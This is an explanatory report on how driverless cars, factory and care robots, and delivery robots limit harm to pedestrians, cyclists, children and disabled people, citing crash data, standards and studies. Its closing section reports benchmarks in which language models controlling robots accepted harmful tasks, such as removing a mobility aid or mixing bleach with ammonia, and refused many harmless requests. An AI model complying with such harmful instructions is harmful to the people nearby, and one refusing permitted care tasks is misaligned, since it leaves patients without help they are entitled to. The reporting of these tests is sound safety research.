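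With a hard limit, a small error near the threshold can reverse the planner's decision, a problem that weights share only partly. If the planner underestimates the cyclist's risk on the close pass by a tenth, its estimate of 0.00108 falls under the cap of 0.0011, and the pass becomes acceptable. Overconfident forecasts cause errors in this direction. An operator could lower the cap to allow for them, but every trip would take somewhat longer. Another kind of hard limit uses a distance that is provably long enough to stop in, so it depends less on estimated probabilities.

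Later planners combine the two approaches in different ways. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, describe the method behind the simulated car that stayed behind a cyclist in dense oncoming traffic. Their planner learns by trial and error from recorded traffic that includes pedestrians and cyclists. It earns rewards for driving well and incurs costs for risk, calculated as collision probability and harm, and it must keep the expected total cost below a threshold η. During training, the software maximises

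reward − λ(cost − η),

and raises the weight λ whenever the cost exceeds the threshold. Designers therefore choose the limit, and training finds a weight that enforces it. Since dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, the software also replays them more often than ordinary ones.

This limit applies to the average over many drives, so it doesn't guarantee anything to a particular cyclist. A planner could pass one person dangerously and stay below the limit by being very careful around everyone else. The training data also made vulnerable people easier to predict than they are. Li and Okhrin used a forecasting network for other vehicles. For pedestrians and cyclists, they used the path the person actually took, with random noise added, which wouldn't be available to a car on the road. Their planner reduced risk more than the methods they compared it with, though some of that advantage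 might disappear with real forecasts.

They also mention a planner that ranks road users and reduces their risks in order of priority. If cyclists ranked first, it would choose the wide pass in the example, even if that made a head-on crash a hundred times more likely. A strict ranking gives the weaker party the most dependable margin, but it doesn't limit the added risk to others.

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) keeps a weighted formula but multiplies each person's expected harm by a measure of inequality and by a weight for that person. The inequality measure is squared, so one large imbalance counts for more than several small ones. A designer could protect cyclists by raising their personal weight, but someone would again have to choose the number. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) starts instead from the reasons of everyone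 affected, including road users, policymakers and society, who may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently.

To give unprotected people extra margin, the evidence favours setting a separate, lower cap on their risk and then choosing the remaining path with the lowest total risk. The cap keeps the planner from reducing a cyclist's margin to save a passenger time. In the simulations, minimising total risk protected vulnerable users nearly as well as the more complicated mix, so the equality term could have a small weight or none. The sampler should always include a trajectory that slows down and stays behind, because a strict cap may otherwise leave the planner with only bad ways to pass.

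## Do driverless vehicles protect people on foot and on bicycles, and all of them equally?

Outsiders can't easily inspect the weights and limits inside a commercial planner, but they can count injuries in crashes involving its cars. Waymo, which has the longest usable record, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, Waymo counts 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians and estimates that human drivers would have had 93. It counts 9 involving cyclists, against an estimated 65, and 8 involving motorcyclists, against an estimated 43.

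Waymo's cars therefore had one such pedestrian crash about every 39 million miles, while human drivers would have had one about every 3 million. The gap is too wide to be due to chance. But Waymo did this analysis itself, and the number of crashes expected of human drivers depends on several choices.

### How Waymo estimates the human figure

Waymo's researchers counted the 7 from reports to the US regulator NHTSA, which requires operators to report any crash in which someone claims an injury. They estimated the 93, starting with police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. They included only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and divided the number of vehicles in injury crashes by the miles people drove there. This gave them a benchmark rate of harm under human drivers, with which they compare the driverless cars.

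They then corrected the human drivers' rate for injury crashes that never reach the police. A federal study estimates that these make up 32 per cent of all injury crashes, so the correction divides the rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. They didn't correct Waymo's own count, because the company must report even minor injuries and its cars' sensors record nearly every contact.

The last adjustment is for where the vehicles drive. In an invented example, human drivers have 0.6 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles downtown and 0.2 in the suburbs. They do 30 per cent of their driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, so their average is 0.32. If a driverless fleet does 80 per cent of its driving downtown, its rate should be compared with 0.52, the rate human drivers would have if they drove where the fleet does. Waymo's researchers make this calculation for small areas within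 each city.

The table includes an extra column with no correction for unreported crashes. The row for other injury crashes is Waymo's totals minus the first three groups.

| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 89% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 80% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 73% |
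| None of these | about 822 | about 159 | 81% | 72% |

Pedestrians gain the most, cyclists somewhat less, and motorcyclists about as much as people in cars. On these figures, Waymo's fleet meets the European experts' rule that no category of road user be worse off than under conventional driving. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also account for about 13 per cent of the injury crashes instead of 20 per cent.

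The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the European Transport Safety Council wanted a stricter one. Waymo's simulations use an attentive, sober driver as the standard, but its researchers can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough adjustment, if half of the 93 crashes involved drunk, tired or distracted drivers, about 47 would remain, and the driverless cars' 7 would still be 85 per cent fewer.

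The comparison leaves out some harm because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match the way police record vehicles. If a cyclist swerves around a stopped vehicle and falls without touching it, the fall is missing from the 9 if the vehicle was a robotaxi, and from the 65 if it was a delivery van. Waymo also divides serious injuries by city but not by type of road user, and it publishes no separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for one. The comparison of 7 with 93 therefore covers injuries of every severity.

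### What outside researchers find

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. To account for unreported human crashes, the researchers removed trivial crashes from the driverless data rather than adding missing ones to the human data. They read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 per cent met that test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. They also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent.

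The agreement doesn't extend to people outside cars, because the study has too few crashes involving them. Waymo had 1 crash with pedestrians, 3 with cyclists and 1 with motorcyclists. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 4 with pedestrians and between 2 and 3 with each of the other two groups. Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was therefore 1.19 times the human rate, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69.

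The filter also removed 33 of the 39 crashes involving a pedestrian across all operators. Teoh and colleagues judged, for example, that someone who complains of pain but walks away would probably not have called the police. This is a sensible way to match police records, but it means the study provides little evidence about light knocks, which can still put a frail person in hospital.

The human crash rates in the two analyses differ far more than the percentages do. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.49. In San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS researchers averaged over whole urban areas, including quiet suburbs.

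Their lower rates provide a stricter test of Waymo's record. At 0.084 pedestrian crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 23 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, not 93. They would also have had about 14 crashes with cyclists and 14 with motorcyclists. Waymo's counts of 7, 9 and 8 are all lower, but only the pedestrian count is low enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The test is too harsh, because it assumes that a car in central San Francisco meets no more pedestrians than one in the suburbs, and it counts every minor injury for Waymo but only police-reported crashes for human drivers. Still, it gives some idea of how much the size of the benefit depends on the adjustment for location. Pedestrians benefit with or without that adjustment, but the evidence for cyclists is weaker than the 86 per cent figure suggests.

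Empty cars are another reason for caution about the overall figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure someone. This concern doesn't apply to the figures for pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car carries a passenger.

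Jang's study compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it needs no mileage data and can cover every operator. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones. In rear-end crashes, other drivers ran into the driverless vehicle about eight times as often as it ran into them. The study doesn't report crashes with pedestrians or cyclists separately, and the mix of crash types can't show how often a fleet hits people.

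Operators' crash descriptions may understate how often driverless vehicles strike other parties. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and decide which party struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless vehicle struck the other party, but the model reached the same conclusion in only 7 of them. Teoh and colleagues used the same kind of text to conclude that the automated vehicle was the striking party in only 3 of 20 collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Their three readers may have judged more accurately than a model, but they still relied on the operators' wording.

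### Operators that don't publish their mileage

Every crash rate above is for Waymo's vehicles. American operators must report crashes but not miles driven, and according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this makes it impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash. The institute's president, David Harkey, considers the current system too poor to monitor a large expansion.

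Teoh and colleagues examined the driverless crashes of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, that were serious enough to report. They found two involving pedestrians, one involving a cyclist and one involving a motorcyclist. These counts can't be judged without knowing how far the cars drove, because they would be a fair record over 50 million miles but a poor one over 2 million. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. A regulator who had assumed that all robotaxis were as safe as Waymo's would have had no figures to correct that mistake.

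### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, even if the road looks empty, because children may step out without warning. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a stopped bus and past the students getting off. The regulator thought earlier cases were very likely, since Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

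By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing school buses, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). In that email, the regulator asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted. The district said one car passed a bus "while the student was still in the road" (NPR, 2025).

The cause was a conflict between two rules in the software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Waiting for a school bus should have been a fixed limit,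 but the software sometimes gave priority to clearing the way.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The new version no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. It also said the change made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had told it that updates were in place.

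On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, this time into the fix. Most of the incidents its investigators had identified took place after 17 November 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, St-Pierre (2026) gives totals of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citation since March.

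A majority of the incidents happened after the update, which counts against the fix, but less than it seems to. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the inquiry opened some fifty weeks after that. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 85 per cent of them would have happened after the update, even if the fleet had not grown. NHTSA has not published the counts, so the rate may have dropped a long way, but it did not drop to zero, which is what a company promises when it reports a defect as remedied. Waymo's clean record since March is also hard to interpret, because a citation requires a police officer or a camera, and few school buses run in summer.

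None of these incidents appears in the comparison of 7 with 93, because no car hit anyone. Waymo argues in the recall report that its sensors could still detect people while the car was passing the bus. That is true of a child in plain view, but a bus hides children better than a parked van does, and a child who runs out from in front of one may reach the car's path in little more than half a second. A machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds could almost stop in that time at 5 mph, the speed to which one Waymo car had slowed before it drove on, but not at 15 mph. By driving on, the cars removed the safety margin that the law provides for children nobody has seen yet. A crash count reflects that added risk only when a child happens to be there.

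### Driving near schools

The nine-year-old whom a Waymo car hit in Santa Monica in January 2026 is probably one of the 7, since Waymo includes minor injuries. According to NHTSA, the car was within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles to notice before she appeared.

Federal investigators recorded the car's speed as 17 mph, well below the posted limit but slightly above the roughly 15 mph that would keep the worst impact with a hidden child to 10 mph. NHTSA is examining questions that can't be answered from a low average crash rate: how Waymo intends its software to behave around schools at these hours, whether it keeps to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact.

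On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three links to video footage as evidence and records no crashes or injuries. The agency opened a review on 9 October, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, to decide whether to grant the petition. It has made no finding against Tesla so far.

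If the allegation proves right, it will matter even without an injury, because speeding lengthens the distance a car needs to stop. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes firmly needs about 6.5 m to stop from 15 mph and about 14.5 m from 25 mph. A human driver who speeds past a school does so in one car, perhaps once, but a fault in a fleet's software can recur at every school on every route until somebody changes the code. It is also one of the easier faults to prevent, because school-zone limits are mapped and signposted, and the car can obey them without having to recognise people.

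### Children within the total

Waymo's figures group injured people by how they were travelling, not by age or disability, so the total for pedestrians could hide a group that gains little. Suppose that one in ten of the pedestrians in the 93 expected crashes, or about 9, would have been a child. If all 7 of Waymo's crashes had injured children, children would be hardly any safer, and adults would have received nearly all the benefit. Nothing suggests that this happened, but with so few crashes, even a complete list of ages would leave much doubt about any one group.

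Researchers can learn more by testing the step before a crash, when the software has to detect a person. The best-known tests are several years old. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern ran standard detection software on photographs from American roads in which people had labeled the pedestrians by skin tone. The software performed about five percentage points worse, on average, on people with darker skin. Poor light and partly hidden bodies did not explain the gap.

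Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight published detectors on a larger set of street images in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a study they began in 2023. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. In the study's first version, the gap for skin tone was about 7.5 points.

Size is an obvious reason for the first result. A child 1.1 m tall takes up about as much of the image's height as a 1.7 m adult who is 1.5 times as far away, so a detector that performs poorly on distant adults will also perform poorly on closer children. Training data that contain few children can add to the problem.

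Wheelchair users present a different difficulty, because some move in ways that are missing from the training data. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a design research centre in Toronto, has described testing automated-vehicle software on a simulated crossing with a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models drove on. After training on more pictures of wheelchairs, they did so again with greater confidence, presumably because the new pictures showed wheelchairs travelling forwards. This is an anecdote about early models, but it suggests that more data about a group can make models more dangerous to its unusual members.

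These results are old and come from research software that worked from single camera images, so they don't describe the robotaxis on the road in 2026. A Waymo car follows each person across many images a second and also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and depends much less on light or skin colour. A child is still a smaller target for a laser than an adult. Operators could use their own recordings to check whether today's commercial systems detect every group equally early, but Waymo's public safety figures don't include this.

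Detecting a person late can be as dangerous as not detecting them at all. A vehicle that reacts in 0.3 seconds has to pass the parked van at 7.6 km/h or less to be sure of stopping for the child behind it. If the vehicle needs another 0.2 seconds to recognise a small body as a person, that speed falls to 2.5 km/h. An operator that knew of such a delay could slow its vehicles wherever children are likely. If it had measured only the average delay for all pedestrians, it would set speeds too high for the smallest of them.

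### How people cross in front of driverless cars

Driverless vehicles that drive carefully could still end up in dangerous encounters if pedestrians behave differently around them. Virtual reality lets researchers study this without putting anyone at risk. In *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026) analysed how 109 people in Toronto and 249 in Newcastle, England, crossed a simulated two-lane road away from any junction. Each person did 12 to 24 one-minute sessions. In some sessions all the vehicles were automated, and in others they were meant to have human drivers.

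The researchers identified the riskiest moment in each session, using measures such as how soon the vehicle and the pedestrian would have collided if neither had changed course. They then grouped the sessions by risk. In Newcastle, 43 per cent of the automated sessions fell into the two riskiest groups, compared with 28 per cent of the other sessions. In Toronto, the figures were 23 and 22 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

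The Newcastle result is less certain than it looks. On a second measure, the two riskiest groups together were again more common with automated vehicles (45 per cent against 32), but the single riskiest group was slightly less common (15 per cent against 19). The margins of error also appear to have been calculated as if every session were independent, although the same people took part repeatedly.

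A close encounter also doesn't show what the pedestrian was thinking. It may happen because someone trusts the car to stop and steps out boldly, or because they can't tell what it will do and hesitate in the middle of the road. Al-Haideri and colleagues suspect misreading or uncertainty, and they cite earlier studies that disagree about whether automated vehicles make people bolder or more careful. The difference between the cities is a reason not to assume that everyone will learn to walk out in front of driverless cars. Waymo's low count of pedestrian injuries on real streets doesn't suggest that such behaviour has cancelled out the safety benefit, though habits may change as the cars become familiar.

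Large vehicles can block a pedestrian's view of other traffic, and good driving by the large vehicle doesn't remove that hazard. In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) had 54 people cross a simulated one-way road with two lanes. Two automated trucks, each 4.1 m high, braked and stopped in the near lane, and an automated car approached in the far lane at 50 km/h. The car gave way in some trials but not in others. For comparison, automated cars replaced the trucks in the near lane.

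People judged the trucks more dangerous and crossed more cautiously in front of them. In rain, when vehicles take longer to brake, this extra caution offset less of the danger. The trucks also hid the car in the far lane. A pedestrian who crosses when a truck stops for them may walk into the path of a vehicle that neither the pedestrian nor the truck's planner has taken into account. A planner that scores only its own vehicle's risk to the pedestrian would rate that stop as safe.

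Ye and colleagues tested three warnings in the most dangerous version of the scene, which combined trucks, rain and a far-side car that didn't yield. The warnings were a display on the vehicle, a sound, and a message projected onto the road near the danger. The projected message worked best overall and left people with larger safety margins, but it would not help a blind pedestrian and would help a small child only a little. To protect them, the car in the far lane has to slow down whenever a stopped truck blocks its view of the crossing.

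## How do robots in workplaces, homes and on pavements limit harm to the people near them?

Engineers can make a robot near people stop before it touches anyone, or let it touch them but limit how hard. Both methods cap the robot's speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, but they require the designer to know different things about the person.

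### Keeping a distance

With speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away the nearest person is, and the robot slows or stops before they get too close. The shortest distance allowed is the protective separation distance, whose components *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out. Written in full, it is

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed. T_r is the robot's reaction time, T_s its stopping time and S_s the distance it travels while braking. C is how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it, and Z_d and Z_r are the possible errors in the positions of the person and the robot. If the sensors don't measure the person's speed, the designer has to assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

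*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates how far from a person a common factory arm, the UR10e, must be to stop before reaching them when it is moving at 5 m/s. The arm travels 2 cm in the 0.004 seconds it takes to react, then 5 cm in the 0.1 seconds it takes to brake. Meanwhile, the person walks 16.6 cm, so the distance needed is 23.6 cm, before any allowance for the sensors. The braking distance looks too short, however, because an arm that slows steadily from 5 m/s to a standstill in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm, which would make the total about 44 cm.

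A slower robot arm can still need more room around it than a faster one. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a separation distance of about 80 cm for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. A person walks more than three times as fast, so the distance depends much more on the person's approach than on the arm's movement.

A designer can also turn the formula round and ask how fast the arm may move when someone is a distance S away. If the arm brakes at a constant deceleration a, and C now covers all the sensor allowances, the answer is

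v_max = √(v_h² + a²T_r² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h.

When the person is standing still, this formula is the same as the one for a car that must be able to stop within the stretch of road visible ahead. Suppose the arm starts braking after 0.1 seconds and slows at 5 m/s², the allowances come to 20 cm, and the person is 1 m away. The arm may move at 1.2 m/s if the person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, but only at 0.8 m/s if a child is running towards it at 2.5 m/s. A controller that assumed everyone moves at walking speed would let the child reach the arm before the arm had stopped.

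This method works well for people who can't get out of the way, because the arm stops even if they are slow, distracted or asleep, as long as the sensors register them. But it needs space, and a small kitchen may not have a metre to spare. It also doesn't suit a robot that washes or lifts people, because that robot has to touch them.

### Limiting the force

Where contact is possible, designers use power and force limiting. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive its speed limit step by step. They treat the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. The spring is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed. By then it has absorbed an energy of

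½ × m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) × v².

A spring under a force F stores F²/2k. If F_max is the largest force allowed on that part of the body, the highest permitted speed is

v_max = (F_max/√k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

In a hypothetical case, a 5 kg robot that could hit a 2 kg forearm may move at up to 1.25 m/s if the contact stiffness is 40,000 N/m and the force limit is 300 newtons. Halving the force limit halves the allowed speed.

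The formula permits a higher speed when the person's arm is lighter, as a child's is. If the forearm weighs 1 kg instead of 2, the permitted speed rises from 1.25 to 1.64 m/s, because the robot pushes a light arm aside more easily. (Zanella and colleagues write at one point that a lighter body part lowers the speed, but their equation gives the opposite.) A designer who adjusted only the weight for a child would therefore make the robot faster. The child's force limit would have to be about a quarter lower than the adult's just to bring the speed back to 1.25 m/s.

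The speed also depends on whether the person can recoil. Someone lying in bed, or with an arm against a wall, can't move away with the impact. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_H as infinite in such cases, which lowers the speed in the example to 0.67 m/s. They point out that the usual technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, doesn't do this. It was written for factories, where most people are on their feet, but in a care home many people near a robot would be in beds or chairs.

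### A hundred healthy adults

The force limits come largely from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turned the results into a table of maximum forces and pressures in ISO/TS 15066. The limits are at least twice as high for contacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

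According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard, kept these limits unchanged. They are now in an annex. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that most annexes are only informative, but that the main text now requires whoever installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures. A robot with a rounded arm can fail this test if its gripper is sharp, which is sensible because the tool often causes the injury.

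For healthy adults, the limits on robot contact probably allow some pain but hardly any injury. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a volunteer study from 2022, explains that researchers usually set the limit at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below it. In that study, pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 values and became unbearable only above them. Even at the most they could bear, very few volunteers had minor bruises. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts on 37 people and found that results vary considerably between studies because researchers use different kinds of contact.

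Force limits based on pain thresholds work because healthy adults feel pain well before they are injured. In an older person the gap may be much smaller. Thin skin can tear or a brittle rib can crack at a force that volunteers in the Mainz pain tests found merely unpleasant. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes may feel nothing while a gripper squeezes their foot, so they won't pull away or call out. Basing the limit on this person's own pain threshold would raise it, although they need a lower one. For older people, people with nerve damage and children, designers need data on injury instead of pain.

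ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to apply 140 newtons of sustained force to a person's chest but only 65 to the face. An arm moving at the chest height of a standing worker may be level with the face of a child or a wheelchair user. Wherever such people may be present, the designer should use the face limit at that height, a relatively easy correction because the specification already contains the number.

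ISO's standard *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots, aids for physically impaired people, service robots in places open to the public, and consumer products, so it doesn't claim to protect the people near them. The companion part on installation also excludes places where "the public or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). A company could move a factory arm into a café or a care home and wrongly treat its certificate as covering everyone there.

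### Homes, and robots that can fall over

*A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists a separate standard, ISO 13482:2014, for non-medical personal care robots. The standard covers robots that fetch things, help people move, or carry people. It relies more on the maker's own risk assessment than on a table of limits by body region. Makers can therefore allow for frail users, but inspectors have fewer fixed numbers to check.

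The same overview lists a crash test in which Paez-Granados and Billard drove a service robot into adult and child dummies at 3.1 m/s, about the speed of a slow jog. They estimated a 50 per cent risk of serious chest injury for the child, while the adult's main risk was a broken shin, at 33 per cent. Keeping the impact speed below 1.5 m/s, or padding the robot, could cut these risks to below 5 per cent. The robot struck the two dummies at different heights, so a bumper designed for adult legs would have protected the child poorly.

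Humanoid robots add a danger that neither method was designed for. An ordinary factory arm locks its brakes when somebody cuts the power, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and may fall on the person who cut it. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m releases about 550 joules, while the 5 kg robot in the forearm example carries about 4. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but a soft cover and a force limit on the arms wouldn't make the fall safe. A wheelchair user may also be unable to get clear in the second or so the fall takes.

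An ISO working group began drafting a standard for industrial robots that balance actively, ISO 25785-1, in 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, control software released in July 2026, can shift a humanoid's centre of gravity to make falls less likely, according to SiliconANGLE. That helps only while the robot has power, so the safer designs for a home are a robot with a wide wheeled base, or one that keeps enough reserve power to lower itself to the floor before switching off.

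### On the pavement

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, when a Serve Robotics delivery robot repeatedly moved into his path. As Chaney accelerated to get round it, the robot stopped and the scooter hit it. Serve said that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way had instead put the robot in Chaney's path. The robot then stopped because a pedestrian was close, and the company treats stopping as its fail-safe state (Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025)).

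Chaney also told Storyful that the robot backed into the scooter, as KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) reported. Serve denies that the robot reversed, according to the news aggregator Particle.news.

By either account, stopping made things worse. A scooter doing 6 km/h covers about 1.7 m in the second its rider needs to react, so a robot that cuts in and stops a metre ahead leaves no time to brake. The rider can't sidestep as someone on foot often can, because a scooter needs a wide turn and may have a kerb on one side. A robot in that position protects the rider better by moving steadily out of the way than by stopping as fast as it can.

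Robots can also harm people by blocking the way. On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots left their station in Chicago at once and crowded a pavement. The company apologised and blamed a deployment error, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The runner who filmed the scene could presumably squeeze past, but a wheelchair user might have had to turn back or go into the road. In October 2019, a Starship robot stopped on a kerb ramp in Pittsburgh, leaving Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, stuck in the road as the traffic lights changed. All of these robots were slow and light enough to pass a test based on impact force.

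Responses have varied. The University of Pittsburgh paused its robot trial after the 2019 incident. Toronto's council banned pavement robots in December 2021, largely out of concern for disabled and older people. Serve promised technical improvements and, according to Particle.news, agreed to set up the accessibility council Chaney had asked for. Other cities are considering whether shared data and revenue from the robots could help pay for more accessible pavements (Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026)).

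Wider pavements would help, but a robot could still block the only ramp. A city could address this directly by requiring robots never to stop on a kerb ramp and always to leave a wheelchair's width free. Inspectors could check compliance from location records without waiting for an injury.

### Robots that take instructions in words

Some newer robots use a large language model, the software behind chatbots, to turn spoken requests into actions. Those actions can cause harm even if the robot hits no one. A robot that gently wheels someone's empty wheelchair into a corner stays within every limit on force, speed and distance, but that person can no longer leave the room.

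Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, gave four chatbots a list of tasks for a robot and asked which were acceptable. Taking a mobility aid away from its user was the only harmful task that all four accepted, and the only one that Microsoft's Copilot, the most cautious of them, got wrong. The test used chatbots from December 2023 and ran each request once. When the study appeared in a journal, King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) presented it as evidence about popular models in general. That generalizes too far, because the software tested was by then almost two years old.

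Moving a wheelchair is often helpful, and becomes harmful only if its owner hasn't agreed. A chatbot that recognises violent words may not detect that the owner's permission is missing.

In a later and larger test, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an alarm or refusing water to a patient who speaks a foreign language. On average, the models broke medical ethics rules in 54.4 per cent of cases. The median rate was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for models that anyone can download. Newer models did better, but extra medical training made no reliable difference. Reminding the 17 worst models to be responsible reduced their average rate only from 90.1 to 84.6 per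 cent.

Some of those instructions would be legitimate from the right person, such as a doctor who wants the robot to increase the oxygen from a life-support machine. A stricter model isn't always safer, because a patient who can't reach the water jug depends on the robot to pass it. Nakao and Takemoto also tested harmless versions of the instructions, and the models refused 11.9 per cent of them on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from one of the safest families, refused 33.5 per cent.

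Both studies asked models for judgements or plans, whereas *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven recent models still refuse harmful requests when they move a robot's arms themselves. The five tasks included stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The models refused 73 per cent of requests for written instructions, but only 18 to 25 per cent of requests when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials in which they directed the position of its grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but did not refuse any request on the real robot.

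The models often didn't connect what they saw with what would happen. In 21 of 22 trials with the two cleaning products, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels, and in 18 of those 21 it still tried to pour the products together. The mixture gives off toxic gas, which is most dangerous to someone who can't leave the room unaided. The doll test is less convincing, since stabbing a doll injures nobody. None of the five tasks involved a mobility aid, so the results don't show whether current models would still take one away.

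Safety also depends on whether a model accounts for the limits of the robot it controls. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents tests based on hospital injury reports and on operating limits, such as a rule against lifting more than 20 kg. According to the summary in *ARC* (2026), no model reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body, and the smaller models that run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newer reasoning model for robots is better at detecting people nearby and triggering a stop. But the company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), says users should not rely on the model in healthcare or wherever a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

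The limits on a robot's force and its distance from people should sit in a separate controller that the language model can't override. The controller can cap an arm's speed at 0.6 m/s whatever the model outputs. It won't detect a cruel request, so the robot also needs a few fixed rules about objects. One rule could forbid moving a wheelchair, cane or crutch out of its owner's reach unless the owner asks.

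### One low limit, or a limit for each person

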